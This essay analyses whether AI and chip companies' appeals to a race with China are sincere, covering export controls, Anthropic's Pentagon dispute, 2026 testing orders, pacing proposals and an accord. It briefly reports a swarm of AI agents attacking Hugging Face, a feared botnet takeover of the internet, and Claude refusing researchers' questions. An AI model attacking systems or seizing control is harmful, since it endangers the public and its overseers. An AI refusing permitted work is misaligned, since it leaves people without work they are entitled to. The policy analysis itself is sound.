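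Much of the disagreement is about when the race will end. Better Huawei chips in 2038 would matter a great deal if the race lasts for decades, but little if it is over by 2030. Huang and Amodei can therefore both believe in the race and want opposite policies.

The evidence so far favors Amodei, because China can come to depend on American chips only if Beijing allows it. Lutnick's "addicted" remark so angered Chinese officials that they told developers not to buy the H20, according to Phenomenal World. When Washington allowed the H200, Beijing held most of the chips back. Chinese companies do want them. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* reports that Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China". But an executive at one large Chinese cloud company dismissed the idea that American chips would slow the country's drive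 for self-sufficiency, according to Anthropic. Huang could answer that Beijing became this wary only after Washington showed that it could cut off supply. That may be partly true, although China's national chip fund is older than the controls.

Phenomenal World raises a different objection, that DeepSeek's R1 discredited the controls either way. If DeepSeek had managed without the best American chips, China did not need them, and if it had smuggled them in, the controls had failed to keep them out. But controls may slow a country down without stopping it. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the controls were meant to keep a company from getting a million chips, not a few tens of thousands.

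### What Nvidia stands to lose

Huang has valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion, so Nvidia would probably oppose tighter controls whether or not it believed the argument about dependence. Its opposition is only weak evidence of insincerity, because sincere companies also seldom support rules that cost them so much. Its conduct on two narrower measures is more revealing.

In his December testimony, Huang said that, as a principle, America should always have access to the most advanced chips first. The Gain AI Act, a 2025 bill, would have made something close to that law by giving American companies the first chance to buy chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. Nvidia led the lobbying that removed the bill from that year's defence package. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, said at the December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting it. Nvidia reported spending about that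 much on all its lobbying in 2025, so the figure must cover other subjects too. Huang answered that he did not know the details of the bill and did not recall calling it "detrimental". A company can agree with a bill's aim and still object to its drafting, but Huang did not make that argument.

The other measure is chip tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in one bill "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia had confirmed the previous December that it had built software to show which country a chip is in. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). This is one man's account,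 with nothing in writing. Nvidia may also have had honest reasons to resist a requirement it could meet, since foreign customers may not want chips that report their location to Washington. Still, tracking would cost an honest seller little and would mainly hurt smugglers, so a company that wanted to keep America's best chips out of Chinese hands would probably welcome it.

Nvidia eventually gave up some sales in China. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips there. It had sold $2.4 billion of them in China in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. That was about 2 percent of its total revenue for the quarter, which Xinhua, the Chinese news agency, put at $115.8 billion. Nvidia was in the middle of a scandal when it stopped, and Beijing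 was already refusing most deliveries. *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) reports that at the end of the month the company said it would require many foreign data-centre customers to use its tracking software and would support limits on chip transfers set by Congress.

For now, the controls may cost Nvidia less than its lobbying suggests. *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion. It also reports that Kress expected no effect on total revenue, because so many other customers are waiting for chips. If Kress is right, Nvidia is probably worried mainly about Huawei's growth, which Huang also warns about in public.

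Huang has long told officials that Nvidia's sales serve the national interest, but he wrote in his testimony that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics." He was apologising for a scandal and may have meant only that he had underestimated foreign spies. Still, the statement is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition with China had been guiding Nvidia's decisions for years.

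### What Anthropic stands to gain

Anthropic sells no chips, so chip export controls cost it no sales. The controls hold back its Chinese competitors and may leave more chips for American companies that are short of them, including Anthropic. OpenAI, which also wants chips kept from China, is in the same position. The two companies' support for controls is therefore very weak evidence that they fear China.

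Amodei told ChinaTalk that the H20 should be banned too and that the bans should be as broad as possible, sparing only unrelated goods such as game consoles. A company in Anthropic's position would want such bans. He also said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods, which counts slightly in the company's favor, though the copying would cost it little.

Turning away customers is a better test. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies majority-owned by Chinese companies, wherever they operate. Amodei has since said that cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party cost several hundred million dollars in revenue. No law required this, and American competitors were free to pick up the customers. A company that was only pretending to fear China would have had little reason to do it. The policy had some commercial benefit, because a customer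 with a Chinese parent could use its access to copy Claude, but Anthropic could have monitored for copying and kept the revenue.

More generally, Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He gives no figures, so the claim is hard to check. Spending on the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is a poorer test of a company's motives than lost customers, because any company would protect its most valuable property from thieves, American or foreign.

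### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's most visible cost came from a dispute with the US government. In July 2025 it was one of four companies to sign Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each, and its models were already running on classified networks. The Pentagon then asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic wanted exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, for which it considered today's models too unreliable.

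On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company would be designated a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon bar contractors from using a supplier's products in Pentagon work. By May the Pentagon had agreed to use models from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems, Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. In June the Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted them after 18 days.

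Hegseth had used two different laws, and the courts ruled differently on each. In August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case requires bad intent on the supplier's part, whereas the appeals court thought that the other law does not. Anthropic is challenging the appeals court's ruling.

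The Pentagon's best argument is that a commander may reasonably not want a tool that might refuse in the middle of a battle. Officials showed the court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms. The judges in the majority found the Pentagon's worry reasonable.

Seventeen former national security officials think the stated reason was not the real one. They told the appeals court that "conclusion first and justification later is the hallmark of pretext", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Hegseth announced the designation four days before he issued the formal finding, and in the census case, too, the decision came before the reason. But the four-day gap is weaker evidence than the census file,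 because the Pentagon had been arguing with Anthropic about these limits for months, whereas nothing in Wilbur Ross's early papers mentioned voting rights.

The officials, including Jake Sullivan, also warned that the ruling could cut the government off from advanced AI while it competes with China. They noted that the Pentagon was still interested in Claude Mythos. If staying ahead of China had been its top priority, the administration would probably have accepted the two exceptions and kept using one of the best American models. It cared more about not letting suppliers set conditions, and it could insist on this because eight other companies were willing to take the work.

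Anthropic also put other concerns ahead of the military contest with China, even though that contest was a reason to deploy faster in government. Amodei has warned that China could use AI to gain a commanding military lead, yet his company accepted slower military deployment because it objected to two uses, only one of which has much to do with fighting China. This does not make his warnings insincere, since someone can fear the Chinese army and still think that an unreliable weapon is a poor answer to it.

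The net cost is harder to judge. Anthropic lost federal business, and some contractors became wary of its products, but Harris and Cho note that the dispute also brought a surge of public interest in Claude. Like Weyerhaeuser under the spotted owl protections, Anthropic may have gained more than it lost. It could not have counted on that in February, when it faced a government-wide ban.

### Company by company

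Nvidia has the weakest record of supporting race policies that would cost it money. It resisted a law that would have put American buyers first and opposed mandatory chip tracking that it apparently could have managed. It gave up its Chinese sales only when they were small and politically dangerous. Huang may sincerely believe that selling chips keeps China dependent, but he has not yet supported any measure on China that would cost Nvidia much.

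AMD has the same interest as Nvidia and has taken nearly the same position, with less publicity. CEO Lisa Su's support for controls on the most advanced chips costs AMD little, since those controls already exist. There is too little evidence to say whether she would support them if AMD could choose.

Anthropic has the best record of supporting race policies that cost it money, because it gave up Chinese-owned customers rather than because it supports chip controls. Giving up those customers is fairly strong evidence that its leaders fear China. But neither that decision nor its dispute with the Pentagon made it deploy anything sooner. In both cases it sold less AI, so its leaders may fear China even if that isn't why they release new models so quickly.

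## What happened when safety checks and a slowdown were proposed in 2026?

A company that hurries only because its rivals do should welcome a rule that slows everyone down. American AI companies had three chances to back something like that in 2026: a testing order in May, a call for a slower pace in September and proposals for legislation in November. Anthropic and OpenAI supported outside testing and a slower pace, while Meta resisted both. Elon Musk lobbied against outside testing but endorsed a slower pace. None of them slowed their product releases by much.

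These proposals would have bound American companies without waiting for Chinese ones. A company that accepted them was therefore probably not deploying quickly mainly because of China. A refusal is harder to interpret.

### The order Trump postponed

Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in the spring because of its skill at finding security flaws in software. In April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing head of the Federal Reserve, called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting to warn them about it. Officials then spent weeks negotiating an executive order that would have let companies voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported it, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

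President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, and executives were already travelling to the ceremony when he called it off. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead. *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026) describes an administration split into factions over the order.

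David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, called Trump that day. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg reportedly made similar calls. Earlier in the week, Sacks had attended briefings on the order and had reportedly said he would not oppose it. Politico reported that Sacks then told Trump that voluntary testing would work as a licensing system in practice and slow down releases, and that a future administration could easily make it mandatory.

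Neither objection depends on China, and both would appeal just as much to a company that feared only its American competitors or wanted no regulation at all. But Sacks also believes that the United States is in a potentially existential race with China, and on that view slower releases are how America would lose. The worry about licensing also had some basis, because a week earlier Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had suggested reviewing AI models the way regulators review new drugs. The White House chief of staff had publicly rebuked him for it.

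If Chinese models are about seven months behind, a company that waited the full 90 days for testing would have used up around two-fifths of the American lead in released models. But 90 days was the maximum, testing was voluntary, and a company could have worked on its next model while the agencies tested the last one, so the American lead in research would hardly have changed.

A wish to protect their own launch dates doesn't easily explain the calls from Musk and Zuckerberg. Anthropic and OpenAI had the strongest models that spring, so testing would have delayed those competitors first. Musk and Zuckerberg may have expected to catch up soon, feared the precedent, or agreed with Sacks about China.

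Trump also faced pressure from supporters who wanted safety checks. More than 60 of them, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had just signed a letter urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. A Future of Life Institute poll found that 79 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to test AI models. The institute is not neutral, so the poll's wording may have raised that figure, but other polls also found that most Republicans feared AI's effect on jobs.

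### A weaker order and a stricter practice

Trump signed a milder order on 2 June. It encourages developers to give the government and certain critical infrastructure operators access to a model 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order expressly says it does not create any mandatory licensing or clearance before release. Agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary scheme, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

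Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department went much further and imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls the controls the first major use of export law against AI models rather than chips, and links them to growing concern that military and intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries could misuse such models.

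The department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some American organisations in late June and lifted the controls on 30 June. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reports that Anthropic had by then agreed to add new classifiers (programs that screen requests) to block harmful hacking, give the government access to future models before release, and report on jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards. Some ordinary coding work had to fall back on an older model while Anthropic adjusted the classifiers. The access before release is close to what the postponed order would have invited companies to offer.

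At the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Sam Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after saying it had received a green light. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with the government but would not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*).

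In May Trump said voluntary testing might endanger the lead over China, but within two months his administration had held up the newest models of both leading companies. Fear of foreign rivals was apparently one of the reasons. Here the race between states delayed public release, the opposite of what people who make the race argument usually predict. It is also one of the few cases where outsiders know that a government changed a launch.

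Kahn reported in May that the White House had stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, while it paid less attention to OpenAI's expansion of access to GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable. A company in a commercial race has good reason to prefer a published rule for everybody over private negotiations that might restrict it but not its competitor. Anthropic's and OpenAI's support for the testing order could therefore come from self-interest as well as concern about safety. Their support still counts against the idea that they feared any delay would let China win the race.

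### The call for a slower pace

In late July, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Pacing means slowing gains in AI capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, counts 1,224 signers and stresses that they asked for mechanisms to use later, not for an immediate slowdown. The letter is good evidence that many people inside the companies thought the pace might soon become dangerous and that no company or country could deal with it alone, though their managers decide launch dates.

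On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined them and gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

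Amodei proposed three steps:

- Every frontier company would take in embedded evaluators, outside testers with roughly the access of an employee, who would check whether it kept its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stood in the way.
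- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Amodei's plan did not require companies to take its steps strictly in order, so American laboratories could slow down before China agreed to anything. A company that believed it was rushing because of China would be unlikely to offer this. But the plan depended on the American lead. The essay suggests that an extra year or two for safety research would greatly reduce the risk, and that companies could coordinate their pace without giving up that lead. Most estimates put the lead at under a year, so both claims can be true only if China also slows down or export controls hold it back. Amodei wanted to keep those controls tight.

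The heads of several competitors agreed with Amodei within days. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* quotes Altman as saying that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks and that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", though the details needed work. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Satya Nadella of Microsoft also indicated that he agreed. Zuckerberg was the main holdout among the heads of the big American developers.

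Musk had reportedly lobbied against voluntary testing less than four months earlier. The Hugging Face attack happened in between and is a good reason to change one's mind, but his three words of support don't commit xAI to anything.

Trump rejected the proposals. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, in The Straits Times, quotes him as saying that "we're leading China in AI" and reports that he wants to keep it that way. He called the warnings "a hoax" and said the only safeguard the country needs is a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". He made the hoax remark in a live telephone call with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who has also dismissed the risks as overblown. Nvidia sells chips that customers would have less urgent reason to buy in a slowdown.

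Beijing seemed no keener on a slowdown than Trump was, judging by *China Daily*'s attack on the proposal. Trump and Chinese state media each rejected it on the grounds that it would help the other country. They cannot both be right about who would gain, though each may sincerely distrust the other.

### A hotline and an accord

The US and Chinese governments did talk to each other. Trump took technology executives to a summit with Xi Jinping a week before he postponed the testing order. In September, around a Chinese state visit to the United States, the White House announced steps towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. Amodei welcomed this in a footnote.

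A hotline is useful once something has gone wrong, but it doesn't let either country check whether the other has slowed down, and that inability is the main obstacle to restraint in a stag hunt. An inspector would also need some measure to know whether a laboratory had kept to a limit. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast discussion of that week, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that nobody can measure where the frontier is, although he still thought pacing was a better idea than a pause. The guests also discussed whether China would follow, with the developers Zhipu and Moonshot still "turning the crank".

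On 29 September Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promises to

- monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment;
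- give an internal team the job of making sure those controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor assess them;
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and see that problems get fixed.

The signers agreed that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law as the technology develops, according to the conservative Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes the text at length. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. But it has no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out. Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee, called Trump unserious about the risks.

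None of the accord's four promises limits speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Zuckerberg, who had resisted both the testing order and the slowdown, welcomed the accord as "a significant positive step". Huang signed it two weeks after Trump, speaking over Huang's phone, called the danger a hoax. Because people who disagree this much could all sign the accord, an observer can infer almost nothing from their signatures about which of them would accept a slowdown.

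### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published a second essay proposing a law. Frontier companies would have to assess the risks of each new model, submit to outside testing and host embedded evaluators. The government could block a release, or even a training run, that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.

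Anthropic took some steps on its own. It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment. As an experiment, it also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

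Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated what the delays would achieve. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. These are the median results from its model:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late while other research continues | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
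| A 14-day wait for each new model, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks to AI that fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all office work |
| A 60-to-90-day wait applied to every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months to the same two milestones |

The pretraining delay has so little effect because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect, and says the uncertainty about the longer waiting period is high. Even if the effect of the pretraining delay were five times as large, it would be about two weeks.

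Two or three days is around 1 percent of a seven-month lead over China, so every American company could do what Anthropic did with almost no effect on that lead. Anthropic's voluntary steps are therefore weak evidence of whether it would accept a slowdown that reduced America's lead. Amodei's request for the proposed law is stronger evidence, because a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up between half and 70 percent of the lead if Chinese companies kept their pace, and he did not make China's agreement a condition. He argues that America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that Washington has other ways to hold China back, chiefly the chip bills before Congress.

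In Amodei's view, then, China limits how long a slowdown can last, and it is one of three reasons he gives for opposing a pause. The other two, AI's benefits and his belief that AI can be built safely, would still apply if China had no AI industry. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. Under this plan, if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

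They disagree mainly over how long it will take to learn to control very capable AI. If a year or two is enough, America might be able to rely on its lead and its chip controls. Lifland thinks it will take many years, longer than any plausible lead, so China would have to take part. Fear of China is therefore a stronger argument against a long slowdown by America alone than against a short one, and nobody in the White House discussions had proposed a long one.

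In a largely sympathetic critique of the November essay, Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say outright whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined. This is the purest form of the slowdown test because it removes the fear of losing to China. Amodei has not answered the question directly.

### Can anyone check?

The blog Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that Anthropic's delay was mostly for show. Only Anthropic knew the original November date and will decide when its security is good enough to start. The company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October. In the meantime it released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

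The prospectus is also the best evidence that the delay is real, as the blog's writer concedes, because companies face legal trouble for false statements in one. Anthropic had made a longer delay before. Amodei wrote in October that it had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Four months is a serious setback in a market where American companies are weeks apart. For part of that time the delay was not entirely voluntary, since the White House was also restricting who could have the model.

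The embedded evaluators should be able to confirm such things in future. Anthropic has said it will give six people from the research group METR employee-like access. Four METR researchers have already spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that its AI was improving about twice as fast as in earlier years, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. A co-founder said the evidence could have helped competitors speed up their own research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Mowshowitz says the evaluators are not getting everything that "employee-like access" implied, because companies have intellectual property to protect.

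The explanation is plausible. It also means that competition limits the checks that would let competitors trust one another enough to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder for this reason.

### Is the slowdown itself a pretext?

Sacks responded to the September essay by alleging regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to serve themselves. On this view, a leading company asks for rules that newer rivals can't afford to follow. Yandle's bootleggers wanted rules for much the same reason. Dave Karpf, a critic with very different politics, makes a similar point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He argues that Amodei wants government to require the testing that Anthropic already does, which would give Anthropic an advantage over companies that have yet to start.

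Some of the November proposals are hard to explain as regulatory capture. Amodei opposes using a federal law to stop states from passing stricter rules, and says that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking legal protection would have asked for the opposite, as OpenAI did on state laws in 2025. The waiting period is more ambiguous. If every company has to wait 75 days before using its new model for research, a company that is two months ahead stays two months ahead, which benefits it. But a company that expects AI to build better AI also expects its lead to grow, and the wait would reduce that growth.

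Sacks made a stronger point when he told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. Anthropic showed with Mythos that they don't need it. The companies usually reply that stopping alone only helps less careful developers. That is a reasonable argument, but it applies to all competitors, not only Chinese ones, and Amodei's strongest competitors are in the same city as Anthropic.

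Sacks's position is also hard to reconcile with his own warnings about China. He said he would support a company's decision to slow down voluntarily, but if the leading American laboratory did so, America's lead would shrink just as it would under a rule requiring a slowdown. Sacks could answer, probably correctly, that other American companies would take its place. In that case, the country's position depends little on any one company's speed, and no single company can claim that it must hurry to beat China.

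Sacks also suggested that the companies wanted to slow down because they feared enormous damages claims if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. This may well be one of their motives, but it hardly discredits them, since liability is meant to make companies careful and Amodei wants to keep it.

The timing invites suspicion because Anthropic published its first pacing essay while it was preparing to sell shares. Talk of AI too powerful to build quickly also flatters a company that builds it. Reuters, which Karpf cites, reported in August that Anthropic was expected to tell investors it saw more than $30 trillion in potential revenue. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to the business, and writes that he "is not worried enough to delay going public."

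Anthropic's motives are hard to infer from the timing. Buyers of a new share usually want to hear about growth, and Anthropic's prospectus warned them that safety measures could slow its progress against competitors and reduce its revenue. Amodei published the second essay after the sale, too late to raise the offer price. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent that morning, but a large index was adding the company that day, so some funds had to buy regardless of what he had written. Anthropic had also backed the testing order in May, when it had fewer investors to impress.

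Karpf's best criticism concerns the evaluators' independence. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority. An evaluator who works at Anthropic's offices and earns a fraction of what its employees earn will sooner or later apply for a job there. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed. The November essay partly answers this criticism by calling for legally required evaluators and a government agency with the power to block models. It also says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, which is close to Karpf's view. Until Congress acts, though, METR's access depends on Anthropic's permission.

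On 18 September, six days after the first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They claimed that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026).

The economic reasoning behind the suit is sound. Companies that all agree to improve their products more slowly can save a lot of money on research without losing customers to one another, so they might want a slowdown even if AI were perfectly safe. Support for a mutual slowdown is therefore weaker evidence of concern about safety than it first appears. But Amodei had openly asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, which companies trying to fix a market seldom do. Altman said that safety work did not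 need to wait for a waiver. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The companies kept competing, which is probably their best defence in court. Google kept releasing Gemini models all autumn, and Anthropic shipped on schedule. But the same conduct is also the best evidence that they didn't mean what they said in September.

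### Who passed the test

| Company | Testing order, May | Slower pace, September | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In favour | Proposed it | Held back Mythos, delayed pretraining, took in evaluators with limited access; kept releasing products |
| OpenAI | In favour | In favour | Staggered GPT-5.6 at the government's request; promised access for evaluators |
| Google DeepMind | No known position | In favour, details to be settled | Released four models that autumn |
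| xAI | Musk reportedly lobbied against | In favour | Signed the accord |
| Meta | Zuckerberg reportedly lobbied against | Against | Signed the accord |

Anthropic passed, though its largest measurable sacrifice, the Mythos delay, came before the talk of pacing, and it gave up little in the later steps. Its leaders asked for binding limits that would not apply to Chinese companies. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that rivalry with China makes Anthropic release quickly, but it fits well with Amodei's complaint about commercial incentives.

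OpenAI's stated positions were adequate, but it has done less than Anthropic to back them up, since its one known delay came from government pressure. Google DeepMind's support was conditional, and it could have spaced its Gemini releases further apart if it meant to slow down. It may have reasoned, as nearly all the companies do, that there was no point in slowing down first.

Musk's record supports both explanations, while Meta's is consistent. Zuckerberg opposed both a voluntary delay and a mutual one, and accepted only an accord that had no effect on speed. If his reason were fear of China, Meta should be willing to accept a slowdown with inspections that included China. Nobody has offered the companies one yet, because Washington and Beijing have got no further than a hotline and a plan to talk.

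## If the race is real, does it justify faster release and lighter rules?

If the United States and China are racing and American leaders sincerely fear losing, that would justify some haste, mainly in getting AI to people who defend computer networks and to parts of the armed forces. The race is a much weaker reason to release products to the public sooner or to drop safety rules.

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the step from race to lighter rules the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that it makes sense only if three premises all hold:

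- A lead gained through speed lasts.
- Rules slow development substantially, so removing them buys real speed.
- Getting ahead makes a country safer by more than hasty, lightly governed deployment makes it less safe.

Abiri rejects all three, with good evidence on how quickly leads fade but much weaker evidence on the burden of rules. Abiri also attacks an extreme doctrine, in which every extra month is worth more than *any* reduction in risk. Few officials would accept that, and the White House's own AI Action Plan calls for testing frontier models. A more reasonable version is that some months are worth more than some rules, and its defenders have to argue it rule by rule.

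### Does a lead gained by speed last?

There are sensible reasons to expect an early lead to last. Frontier data centres cost billions of dollars, export controls deny rivals the best chips, and businesses that have built one company's AI into their software find it expensive to switch.

Abiri's evidence against this comes mostly from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent by February 2025. During 2024 the gap on a widely used knowledge test also fell, from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3. Both gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and nearly twelve times as much private investment.

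The gap has since widened a little, to 2.7 percent in March 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 on Arena and the best Chinese model, from ByteDance, scored 1,464 (The Next Web, 2026). The summary in *Technical Performance*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, still calls the gap "effectively closed".

These percentages mean very little, because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model would change nothing about which one people prefer, but it would cut the gap from 2.7 to 1.6 percent. The difference in points is what matters. On a standard rating scale of this kind, a model that is *d* points ahead wins a share of votes equal to

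1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

With *d* = 39, voters would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. They mostly ask ordinary questions, though, and a near tie on those is consistent with the lag of about seven months that other tests show.

With a lag of seven months, each American advance stays exclusive for only a short time, but American companies have usually had another ready by then, so the country has been ahead almost continuously. This record is weaker support for the durable lead premise than it looks, because the people most worried about China mainly credit chips for the lead, and a government can protect an advantage in chips without relaxing any rule on AI models. Tarun Chhabra, who now works for Anthropic, told senators that access to chips and chip-making tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra). Dario Amodei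 wrote in his June 2026 essay that export controls had been a major contributor to the American lead.

Some of Abiri's reasons for expecting leads to fade have also weakened. One is the openness of AI research, since developers released almost two-thirds of 2023's large general models as open source. But the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 0.5 percent in August 2024 to 3.3 percent in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

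### What o1 gave away

Arbel and Tokson object to the idea of winning an AI race. The space race ended when astronauts reached the Moon, but armies and companies will go on improving AI after any breakthrough. Arbel and Tokson argue that a lasting military victory would require using a temporary advantage to conquer China, wreck its ability to do AI research, or frighten it into permanent submission.

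They also think racing ahead can help the other side, because knowledge spreads to rivals. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek's V3 model has repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT and reproduced GPT-4's jokes, which suggests that DeepSeek trained it on a good deal of output from OpenAI's models.

Their most important example is o1. Researchers had long suspected that a model would do better if it used more computing power to work through a problem before answering. Nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the gains would hold up at scale, so a laboratory with few chips had to weigh the idea against many others. The release of o1 in September 2024 showed everyone that they did, and DeepSeek's R1 followed four months later.

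Suppose a laboratory divides its research budget equally among five unproven ideas. If a rival's product shows which one works, the laboratory can spend five times as much on that idea without buying more chips.

The release of o1 also changed the contest by giving Chinese engineers a new method they could improve through ingenuity. Before that, Arbel and Tokson write, much of the American lead rested on chips, data and money.

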